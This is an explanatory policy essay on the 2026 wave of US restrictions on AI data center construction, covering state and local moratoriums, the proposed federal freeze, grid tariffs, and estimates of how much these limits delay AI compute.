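# Are limits on domestic AI data centers useful when rival states keep building?

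## What the restrictions are and who has adopted them

An AI data center is a large building or campus that houses the specialized chips on which artificial intelligence runs, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. In 2026 a growing number of American towns and counties, and then whole states, began to limit the construction of these centers, and two members of Congress proposed a nationwide freeze. Many supporters of the limits care about electricity bills, water or noise. Some want to slow AI itself because they think it is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. The usual reply to them is the competition objection, which holds that China will keep building whatever the United States does, so American restraint would hand the country's advantage to its rivals. The strength of this objection depends first on what the limits stop, which differs considerably from one limit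 to another.

### Compute and megawatts

The chips supply compute, the computing power that AI developers use to train and run models. To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, processing huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running a model means using the finished version to do tasks such as answering a question or writing software. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model answers millions of people, and the total can rival the compute used to train it. Much of the hardware can do either job. A limit on data centers therefore reduces the compute available for both, and the developer decides whether to cut back on training more powerful models or on serving customers.

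People in the industry measure a data center by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), rather than by floor space or number of chips. Companies often keep their chip counts secret, and a chip bought this year does far more than one bought three years ago. Power is harder to hide because a utility or a gas plant has to supply it, and it limits how many chips can run at once. It is still only a rough guide to compute, because an operator who replaces old chips with more efficient ones gets more computing from the same megawatts.

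A 50 MW data center typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, according to *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cuddy & Feder. The biggest sites are much larger. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 618 MW for six buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, or about 100 MW per building. Peak demand on the whole Texas grid has never been much above 90 GW.

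### Where a government can intervene

A compute-infrastructure restriction is any rule that stops, delays or caps the building or powering of data centers, or makes either more expensive. The moratorium, a temporary stop on new approvals or construction, gets the most news coverage. A developer normally needs properly zoned land, environmental permits and a grid connection, and a different authority controls each.

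Local governments, which control zoning, moved first. More than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). State environmental agencies can withhold air and water permits, which matter more where a site burns gas to make its own electricity. Grid operators can refuse to connect a finished building. None of these powers amounts to a ban by itself, because a developer without a grid connection may install turbines, and one waiting for an air permit may already be building.

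Most of the measures apply only above a size threshold, which is 20 MW in some bills, 50 MW in New York's order, and 75 MW for grid connections in Texas. A single building at the Abilene site exceeds even the highest of these thresholds, so all of them cover the sites that matter most for advanced AI. The lower thresholds also cover many ordinary facilities.

Milder rules change who pays for data centers' electricity and grid upgrades. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that makes users above 20 MW pay the true cost of their electric service, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ratepayer protection pledge*. New Jersey has since created a separate class of electricity customer for data centers, as T&D World's *New Jersey Governor Signs Data Center Fair Share Act* reports. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to prove that they control a site, to pay for most of the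 grid upgrades they need and to accept disconnection in an emergency. In June 2026, six regional grid operators were ordered by their federal regulator to justify or change their existing rules, and they have since proposed rules on deposits, credit support and the recovery of upgrade costs. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes these as similar tools in different regional designs.

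Rules like these add friction, meaning delay, cost or uncertainty that slows an activity without forbidding it. But some can speed up serious projects. For example, a deposit that drives speculative applicants out of the queue can let a serious project connect sooner.

### The state record to December 2026

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of new data centers. Its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium on new facilities above 20 MW while a council studied their effects on the grid, prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine did abolish its tax incentives for data centers.

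New York followed with the first statewide moratorium to take effect. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to draw 50 MW or more. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline, although the pause was announced as lasting up to a year. It runs until a state department completes an environmental impact statement on the industry. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the order does not affect local approvals or projects whose permit applications were already complete, and it exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

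New York's moratorium may not hold back much AI capacity. The state had not attracted the very largest sites when the moratorium was announced, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), though more than 12 GW of large power users, including data centers, were seeking connections there. The legislature passed its own, tougher one-year moratorium on June 4, with a threshold of 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had not acted on it by late November and has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

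Texas matters more because developers want to build far more there. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking grid connections, to be completed "before any data center project moves forward" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large power users and no longer approving the switch-on of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Sites already operating kept running. On September 21 Abbott also paused environmental permit approvals for data centers, which Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, called the latest of several escalating moves before the November election.

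The permit pause did not stop all permitting. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. The environmental agency replied that it was complying. In October it suspended another 17 construction permits and shut down an automated portal that was still approving them. Suspensions did not always stop construction. The Houston Chronicle checked state records and satellite images for 14 projects and found construction advancing at at least six of them, according to a review quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers relied on other permits that were still valid, and some built with no active permit. The operators say they followed the agency's orders.

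Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later his office told the agency to resume permitting, and by November 16 it had. Several outlets then reported that the whole freeze was over, including Tom's Hardware in *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects this on two counts. Only the permit pause has ended, and as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. The figure of 1,800 also counts requests in ERCOT's queue, which add up to 474 GW, more than five times the record demand of the entire Texas grid. Much of that was never going to be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW from the study. Using the queue to measure what the Texas pause blocked therefore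 overstates its effect several times over.

ERCOT plans to finish its audit by December 10 and present it to the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). At a commission meeting on December 3, ERCOT reported that 95% of the projects in the audit had answered its questions. Only six of the more than 400 projects were willing to make their answers public. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has pledged her own moratorium, and developers are hurrying to get permits before then, so announcing a restriction can speed up approvals at first.

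New Mexico may adopt restrictions at about the same time. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to issue an order on her first day pausing new large-scale data center projects until the state has rules for them, and legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months. When the sponsors first proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*.

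Federal policy has gone the other way. On December 3 President Donald Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approvals for energy and infrastructure projects, limits who can sue over them and makes it harder for courts to block construction. It also requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that he presented the law as a way to compete with China.

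### The freeze proposed in Congress

The most far-reaching proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would cover the whole country. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24. Under the bill, construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The word "proceed" means the freeze would halt construction already under way, whereas New York's order stops new permits.

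The bill covers a facility if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any facility that can draw more than 20 MW and either delivers at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Dense racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI hardware, so this second test would cover a site even if its owner denied using it for AI. The bill treats adjacent sites under common control as one, which prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by dividing a campus into small pieces.

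Existing data centers could keep running. Whether they could install newer chips is less clear, because the bill does not define "upgrading" either. If the term covers new chips in existing buildings, the freeze would come close to a cap on American compute; otherwise, operators could keep adding compute in those buildings. Enforcement looks weak for such a large measure. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, but the text sets no fines.

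No date ends the freeze. It would last until Congress passed one or more further laws that met a list of conditions and expressly terminated it. Those laws would have to ensure that

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies in place to prevent job displacement;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

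Congress could enact the first of these conditions in a single session. Others are outcomes that no law can guarantee, and a strict reader could say the conditions would never be met. But they would bind less than they seem to, because a later Congress could repeal them. They are better understood as the sponsors' opening position in a negotiation.

AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version has nine cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) shows Sanders as the only sponsor in the Senate, with the bill still in committee. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

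### The goals

People who support a moratorium may want quite different things from it, and a measure can deliver one of them while failing at another.

Electricity bills are the most common concern and the easiest to separate from the rest. A rule that makes data centers pay for the power costs they create can protect households without stopping construction. On the same principle, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge in March 2026 to cover the cost of the new power generation they need. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks called the pledge a much better approach to affordability than Sanders's ban. Critics fairly object that nobody can enforce the pledge in court, but that objection is weaker against the law of December 3.

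Protecting the grid can conflict with protecting water and the local environment. If a state refuses to connect data centers to the grid, some developers will build gas plants on site, as several in Texas have chosen to do. This protects other customers' power supply but exposes neighbors to the plants' exhaust.

The debate over jobs involves two separate worries. Mills vetoed Maine's bill for the sake of a town that wanted work. In Abilene, Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Sanders is worried about the much larger group of workers across the country whom AI might replace. A moratorium immediately takes away a town's construction jobs, but it protects the workers Sanders is worried about only if it slows AI.

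AI safety is a stated aim of the federal bill but is largely missing from the state measures. Abbott's audit covers subsidies, power, water, noise and ownership, and Hochul spoke of utility bills and natural resources. A governor who stopped construction over utility bills has good reason to restart it once developers agree to pay. For someone worried about AI, the pause would then have achieved only a delay.

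The last goal is democratic control. Sanders's office says that slowing AI would "give democracy a chance to catch up", and the bill would let affected communities reject a project. A town that votes down a data center has exercised that control even if the developer builds it in the next county instead, although that outcome does almost nothing for AI safety.

The competition objection therefore applies to some of these aims more than others. A county that wanted quiet nights and cheap power loses nothing if China builds more. The objection does apply to anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly or more safely worldwide. It also applies to the side effects of local measures, because a pause adopted to protect water could still reduce the country's lead.

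### Unilateral for a state and for a country

A restriction is unilateral when one government adopts it without a matching commitment from its rivals, which for a state are other states. New York's order doesn't apply in Ohio, so a company that cannot build in New York may build in Ohio instead, for the same customers and under the same federal law. The national total might hardly change. Legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centers by July. State restrictions could in principle combine to approximate a national policy, but so far each state has acted on its own timetable and with its own threshold.

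At the national level, both sides see China as the rival. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "keeping our lead in artificial intelligence over China," the Missoula Current reported, and technology companies have used the same argument against state moratoriums. Other countries matter mainly as places where American companies might build instead, which the federal bill tries to address by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

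The bill's findings cite two industry leaders whose support for slowing AI development depends on others joining. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is cited as willing to support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. The sponsors cite both men in support of a freeze that would begin in the United States on the day of enactment, whether or not any other country had agreed to one.

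## The case for slowing construction through friction

Most of the limits that American towns and states have adopted add friction without forbidding construction outright. A developer can still build later, elsewhere, or at a higher price, and decides whether the project is still worthwhile. Even a temporary ban can work this way. A one-year moratorium forbids construction while it lasts, but a company planning a campus over five years can treat it as one more delay to budget for. The freeze proposed in Congress has no end date, so it is much closer to a true prohibition.

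In *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, the economist Allison Schrager uses the word "friction" more widely, for anything that may "slow, divert or stop economic activity". She argues that friction reduces growth and helps explain why the United States builds so little housing. She accepts that some friction is useful. Bank transfers, for example, take days partly because banks check identities and look for crime. But she thinks a state's control over data centers is largely an illusion, since another state will build whatever the first one refuses.

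Schrager complains both that refused projects move to the next state and that New York's friction reduces national growth. These complaints are in tension, because the friction can reduce national growth by much only if it slows some construction rather than just relocating it. People who want AI to slow down hope the effect on growth is real, because they want that effect.

### Time, and choices that stay open

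Much of the appeal of delay comes from uncertainty. Nobody knows how dangerous more capable AI systems will be, how many jobs they will replace, or how much electricity data centers will need in ten years. A government that refuses a permit this year can grant it next year with better information, but it cannot easily withdraw approval once a data center has lenders, employees and customers, and sometimes a local government that depends on it for revenue.

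A data center for Oracle and OpenAI is under construction in Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people. The developer's lawyer estimates that the project will raise the township's yearly tax revenue from $500,000 to more than $10 million, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Holds Off on Vote on Support of Oracle Tax Abatement*. Once the township has that revenue, its board is unlikely to oppose the facility.

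In *Democracy vs data centers*, the law professor Angela Zhang (2026) applies similar reasoning to jobs. More computing power makes AI cheaper, cheaper AI spreads faster, and fast adoption can displace workers before institutions have adapted. Slower construction would give them more time. This assumes that slower construction slows AI, which depends on how developers use the chips they already have.

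Delay also makes people wait longer for the benefits of the new capacity. If nobody uses the time to learn anything, the delay only postpones the same decision.

### Speculative projects

Friction also makes it more expensive to request a grid connection. Many requests come from developers with no firm plan to build, as the Texas queue showed, and requiring applicants to commit money early drives those developers away.

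Ohio has measured this effect. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in central Ohio because it could not handle the demand. By 2025, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). That July the state regulator told AEP to write a special tariff (a schedule of rates and terms) and to lift its moratorium once the tariff was in place, according to *AEP Ohio to adopt separate rates for data centers* (WYSU, 2025).

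Under AEP Ohio's terms, a data center above 25 MW must sign a 12-year contract and pay a minimum charge that rises over the first four years, whether or not it uses the power. If it leaves early, it owes three years of payments. Unless its credit is very good, it must also put up collateral equal to half of its minimum charges. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that developers paid for formal studies of about 13,000 MW of the original 30,000 MW, and signed for 5,642 MW after seeing the contracts.

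Ohio's manufacturers' association disputes the starting figure of 30,000 MW, saying that AEP gave it to the media but never used it as a planning forecast, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). But AEP also says that the tariff filtered out speculative projects, so the two sides largely agree about the kind of projects that disappeared. Few of those projects would probably have opened.

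Clearing them away helps other customers, who would otherwise pay for lines to data centers that are never built, but it is weak evidence that extra cost slows AI. AEP still has 17,861 MW under contract, including 12,219 MW from before the tariff. By comparison, the peak demand of all its Ohio customers has ranged from 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years. The tariff may also make the surviving projects harder to stop, because a developer who would owe three years of payments for leaving has a strong reason to finish.

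### Overbuilding in China

Zhang thinks local resistance can keep a country from building data centers it does not need, and she cites China as evidence. In 2022 the Chinese government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project to move computing from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land and energy are cheap. Local governments offered generous subsidies to compete for a share. But many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as chatbots, need quick responses, and distance adds delay. Wind and solar power are intermittent, and sending electricity over long distances is difficult. Some western data centers now run at an estimated 20–30% of capacity, and China reportedly canceled more than 100 projects between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* also describes speculative overbuilding that has left many data centers idle.

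Neighbors can delay American developers' projects. In Zhang's view, the delay forces developers to answer questions they might otherwise avoid, such as who will use the facility and what happens if it earns too little. It also gives ordinary people a say over an industry that has rarely consulted them.

Her account of China is convincing, but it applies only partly to the United States. Chinese local governments paid for data centers in the wrong places. American technology companies mostly risk their own money and their lenders', so they already have reason to ask who the customers will be. The closest American equivalent to the Chinese subsidies is the sales tax exemption that nearly 40 states offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026). Ending those exemptions would impose financial discipline more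 directly than public hearings do, because residents at hearings object to noise and electricity bills but rarely to weak business plans.

People who want less AI also have little reason to welcome this argument. If opposition stops only the data centers that would have stood idle, the amount of useful compute stays the same and the money goes to better sites. Zhang does not want a shortage, and she accepts that opposition could go too far and leave the United States without the computing capacity it needs to compete.

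### Investors' confidence

Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of technological predictions, hopes that friction will end the AI boom, which he considers a financial bubble. He thinks investors keep funding it because a steady run of product launches and confident forecasts persuades them that AI is inevitable and arriving fast. Local fights against data centers would slow construction and interrupt that run, and investors would begin to doubt. Karpf calls this activism a "bankshot" because it would work indirectly, through investors. When the bubble bursts, he expects the companies to lose much of their political power and the public to get a chance to set the rules.

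Investment has continued so far. In July Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Amazon To Invest $1B Into Data Center Communities Amid Backlash* (2026). The Saline project attracted $16 billion from Blackstone, PIMCO-managed funds and others while residents were still protesting, as CBS News' *$16 billion data center campus in Saline Township secures financing, construction underway* reported.

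Karpf's argument also depends on AI being a bubble. If customers keep buying AI services, a shortage of data centers raises the price of existing compute, which benefits investors who own it. Friction could matter more in a downturn, when lenders are nervous and a few months' delay might prevent a project from getting its loan.

### What communities have gained

The best-supported argument for friction is that it gives communities bargaining power. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to cover the full power costs of its data centers and to stop asking for local tax breaks, and OpenAI said its Stargate sites would not raise local electricity prices. The White House pledge on power costs followed in March. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon vows US$1 billion for data centre towns, decries ‘myths’*, in October Amazon promised host communities more than $1 billion over five years and annual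 figures on energy and water use. Amazon also gave up the nondisclosure agreements that had stopped local officials from telling residents about a project. Google now says it will pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of its new campuses.

Opposition probably caused much of this. In August the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans warned the industry to "fix the toxic brand" of data centers or suffer for it in elections. One developer told the AP that it had become "impossible to build" without community support.

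But the sums are small for these companies. Amazon's pledge comes to about $200 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what it plans to invest in 2026. Amazon says it had already spent more than $1 billion on such communities over the previous three years, so it is hard to tell how much the backlash added. And none of these promises concerns how companies train, test or release AI models. Communities bargained over money, water and secrecy, and offered permission to build in return.

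A community also needs the legal power to refuse, which Saline Township turned out to lack. On September 10, 2025, its board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for the data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued two days later, arguing that the township, which had no industrial land, was unreasonably excluding a legitimate use. The township agreed to a settlement that its attorney called "the lesser of two evils", and the judgment that let the project proceed reached the court on October 15, five weeks after the refusal. The terms included $14 million for farmland, fire services and community projects, a noise limit of 55 decibels, and a ban on using the site's water for cooling (Planet Detroit, 2025).

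The judgment also committed the township to support a 50% tax break for 12 years. The developers valued the property at about $4.8 billion at the time, but by July 2026 the figure was $43 billion. Residents cheered when the board voted 5–0 to limit the break to the original amount, although its lawyer had warned that defying the judgment could cost billions of dollars in damages (The Saline Post, *Saline Township Votes for Smaller Tax Abatement, Data Center Developer Considers Options*). Within days the board reversed itself and granted the full break (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*). *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) puts its value at $147 million a year, about ten times the one-off payments that the township had won. The State Tax Commission still had to approve the break in November.

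The board's refusal thus delayed the developer by about five weeks on a 1,383 MW site, which has more than twice the estimated power of the six buildings at Abilene. The first part of the site should open in early 2027, according to WVPE's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* (2026).

Other places may do better. The township's attorney thinks that communities with some industrial land have more room to say no. In Frederick County, Maryland, developers who still needed approval offered $110 million, including $30 million for an elementary school, and cut the planned floor area by almost 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. That cut is one of the few concessions that make a project smaller, though a smaller building can hold as many chips if the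 operator packs them more densely.

### A comparison with nuclear programs

Partial barriers have been used for longer against nuclear weapons programs. For decades, supplier countries have restricted sales of the equipment and materials these programs need. Defenders of these controls usually argue that they cannot stop a determined government but do make its task slower and more expensive, which leaves more time for diplomacy.

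The timing of nuclear weapons projects fits the case for friction. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans tries to explain why these projects became less efficient. All seven countries that began dedicated projects before 1970 got the bomb, after about seven years on average. Hymans counts only three successes among the ten that started later, and those took about 17 years.

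The controls may not have caused the slowdown. In Hymans's account, success depends on politics as much as engineering, so a badly run project could fail even if it could buy everything it needed. R. Scott Kemp, another researcher, argues that restrictions on supply are failing and that governments rely on them too heavily, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The comparison with data centers is also loose, because nuclear suppliers withhold goods from someone else's program, which is more like limiting chip sales abroad than a country limiting its own construction. Still, the nuclear record shows that a barrier with gaps can coexist with a delay of many years, so the fact that some projects get through doesn't prove that a barrier has failed.

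### Whether construction is the right target

Many critics of the moratoriums share their supporters' worries about AI but think that opposing data centers is the wrong way to address them. Schneier and Sanders (Nathan, not the senator) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that opposition works best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead, while well-funded projects have the resources to overcome it. The companies can withstand losing a good share of their proposals, and may prefer a fight over buildings to one over their growing wealth and political influence.

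Ohio and Saline both fit this description. On the other side, the campaign group Food & Water Watch says in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that more than $130 billion worth of proposed projects were defeated or canceled in 2026. That is a large sum even compared with the $600 billion or more that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest this year. But it is the value of proposals, some of which may never have had funding.

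Karpf replies that people use the tools they have. Congress rarely passes laws, and the White House sides with the industry, but a county board may listen. He compares zoning with copyright. Someone who finds a fake pornographic image of herself online will often get it removed faster by claiming copyright than by complaining of abuse. The comparison explains why people angry about AI turn to zoning, but it doesn't show that zoning would be as effective. Schneier and Sanders would continue the local fights and add state regulation of AI and a tax on AI computation. The tax could apply to data centers already running, which a moratorium on construction would not affect.

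A pause may also let politicians appear to act while nobody oversees the industry. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) predicts that moratoriums will calm communities for a while without slowing projects already under way. It argues that they work only if officials use the time to gather data, make companies disclose more and negotiate with residents. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* objects from the left that blocking construction is a "tempting shortcut" that would probably concentrate wealth further. It could do so by making existing data centers scarcer, and therefore more valuable to their owners.

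A pause and oversight can support each other, though. New York tied its pause to an environmental study, and nearly all the audited projects in Texas answered the grid operator's questions while it was holding back new connections. Officials who can withhold something developers need get answers they might not get just by asking. In these cases the answers were about electricity, water and ownership. Overseeing AI itself takes different powers, such as the right to test a model before its release.

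### Whether a weak measure helps or hinders a stronger one

When Senator Sanders announced his bill in March 2026, some people who fear an AI catastrophe opposed it because they thought it would hurt their cause. They expected a freeze to delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most, and a later Congress to repeal it under pressure from the industry. They also expected the public to associate AI safety with the populist left and with complaints about water use, which these critics considered weak. Opponents could then dismiss every later proposal as disguised environmentalism. The critics wanted to use their limited political influence to warn legislators about AI-designed bioweapons and to promote a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors could verify by monitoring compute. Ideally, they thought, the bill would get Washington to discuss a pause but would not pass.

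The feared partisan split has not appeared at the local level. ETV Bharat reported that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers. A Republican governor ordered the pause in Texas, and Brookings notes that Republican representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. In the November elections, dozens of jurisdictions voted to stop construction, according to Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026). The national freeze has far less support among Republicans, and President Trump has warned that communities which reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor".

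The local fights have not obviously used up political capital either. Thubron reports in *Michigan residents voted down a $16 billion Stargate AI data center* that hundreds of local groups have formed, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council after it approved a $6 billion data center. Politicians now have a reason to fear these voters. The critics have a better case for their second worry, that AI safety would get lost among other complaints. Voters in both parties can agree on limits because they dislike high bills and worry about their water, and they might lose interest in a measure that did nothing about either.

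Some people who want a complete halt to advanced AI still favor starting with smaller restrictions. They argue that once a government has restricted something explicitly to prevent dangerous AI, it can extend the restriction whenever a new loophole defeats that purpose. A weaker version of the argument is that a country willing to limit data centers is probably willing to do more. That may well be true, but public concern would then be the cause of both measures, and the first would do little to bring about the second.

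Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Restrictions have spread. In a report on the township's defeat in Saline, Thubron counts at least 19 Michigan municipalities with moratoriums. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, called for a national moratorium after Sanders proposed one. But individual restrictions have tended to soften. AEP Ohio replaced its moratorium with a tariff, and Texas resumed permitting soon after the election. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which had advanced in the House by July, deals with electricity bills. These measures may be good policy, but households that stop paying for data centers have one less reason to oppose them.

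A modest measure is more likely to lead to real limits on AI if its text gives AI risk as the reason and includes a provision that a later law can tighten, such as a size threshold or a requirement to report large amounts of compute. New York's order has a threshold that the state could lower, but the governor defended the order on local grounds.

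## How a limit on construction becomes a delay in AI capability

A limit on data centers slows AI in several steps. When a government withholds a permit, a site opens later and fewer chips are running in the meantime. An AI developer then has less compute than it planned for and finishes its next model later. Companies can weaken the effect at every step, sometimes without trying to.

### From a withheld permit to a later opening

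SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, compared hundreds of local moratoriums with the records of thousands of projects. It found that about 21 GW of planned capacity was in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. A moratorium delays an opening only if it covers the developer's land and type of project, is in force when the developer needs approval, and leaves no way around it.

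Most moratoriums fail at least one of these conditions. Michigan has 45 moratoriums, but they affect almost no planned capacity. Brownsville, Texas, also has one, but SpaceX's planned data center would be on land that the city removed from its city limits. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project by imposing a pause before the developer, NorthPoint, had applied for a zoning exception it needed. Local approval slipped to 2027, and NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

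State pauses are harder to avoid. About half of the data center capacity planned in Texas would generate its own power, according to the research firm Rystad Energy, but the state's permit pause still covered those projects because on-site gas plants need air permits. Shortly before the November elections, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) called a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest risk to SemiAnalysis's national forecast, in which Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity added nationwide in 2028.

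Roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction, while most of the 62.2 GW expected nationally in 2028 had not been started. A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A permit refused in January 2027 would therefore mostly affect sites that would have opened from mid-2028 onward, and models trained at those sites would appear later still. A limit on new permits would do very little to delay dangerous AI that arrives before then. The freeze proposed in Congress would act sooner because it would also stop work in progress.

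### Why the estimates of exposed capacity differ

After the elections, several firms estimated how much capacity the winning candidates might delay. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, published its count in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* includes figures from Goldman Sachs and UBS, and Sunnucks's article *Data center diaspora* gives a figure based on data from the research firm Modo Energy.

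| Firm | Estimate | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | 41% (158.6 GW) | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause |
| Goldman Sachs | About 45% | Planned capacity in states where Democrats could restrict data centers |
| Modo Energy | 26% of 633 GW | Planned capacity in states whose governor-elect intends an immediate halt |
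| UBS | About 30% | Capacity expected to open in 2028 that pauses might affect |
| Rystad Energy | 16% | Capacity the firm expects developers to build that still needs approval |

Modo's estimate of 26% of 633 GW is about 165 GW, almost the same as Cleanview's 158.6 GW. The percentages differ because Modo's list of planned projects is much longer, and a longer list usually contains more projects that nobody will build.

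Goldman's 45% is the share of planned data centers located in states that could adopt restrictions. Sunnucks reported it as the share that moratoriums could delay, but the two would be equal only if all those states stopped every project. Goldman's own forecasts have changed little. In October it raised its estimate of US capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 GW, to 64 GW, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by 5 GW, to 90 GW. It expected political opposition to have limited effect in the short term, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *高盛：数据中心到2027年增长前景基本不变* (2026). After the elections it still thought another 52 GW could open in 2028, but said new policies might moderate the growth, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

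A project's location also doesn't show how far along it is. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that Modo counts 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. A pause on new permits would affect only the 90 GW. Analysts disagree about how much construction has begun nationally. Dabbs reports in *The election's data center glitch* that Cleanview counts 56.7 GW, while the data company Aterio counts 86 GW.

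Rystad Energy's forecast leads to a much smaller figure because it gives speculative projects little or no weight. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 through 2030, but Rystad expects 121 GW to open, based on each project's operator, customer and power supply. If 16% of that still needs approval, the exposed capacity is about 19 GW, roughly an eighth of Cleanview's figure. This estimate is more useful for judging how much a pause will slow AI, because blocking a project that would never have opened does not delay AI.

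A data center can be exposed to a moratorium and still open on time. If the moratorium promised by Texas's governor-elect lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad expects about 3 GW to open at least three months late. That estimate assumes agencies issue approvals about two months after the pause ends. If they take six to eight months, the estimate rises to about 7 GW.

In Rystad's most restrictive case, pauses continue for another year and more than 10 GW is delayed. The country would then have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad does not convert this difference into time, but it can be roughly estimated from the firm's totals. Adding 121 GW over four years means building about 30 GW a year, so the missing 7 GW is a little under three months of construction. At the slower pace Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030, it is closer to three and a half months.

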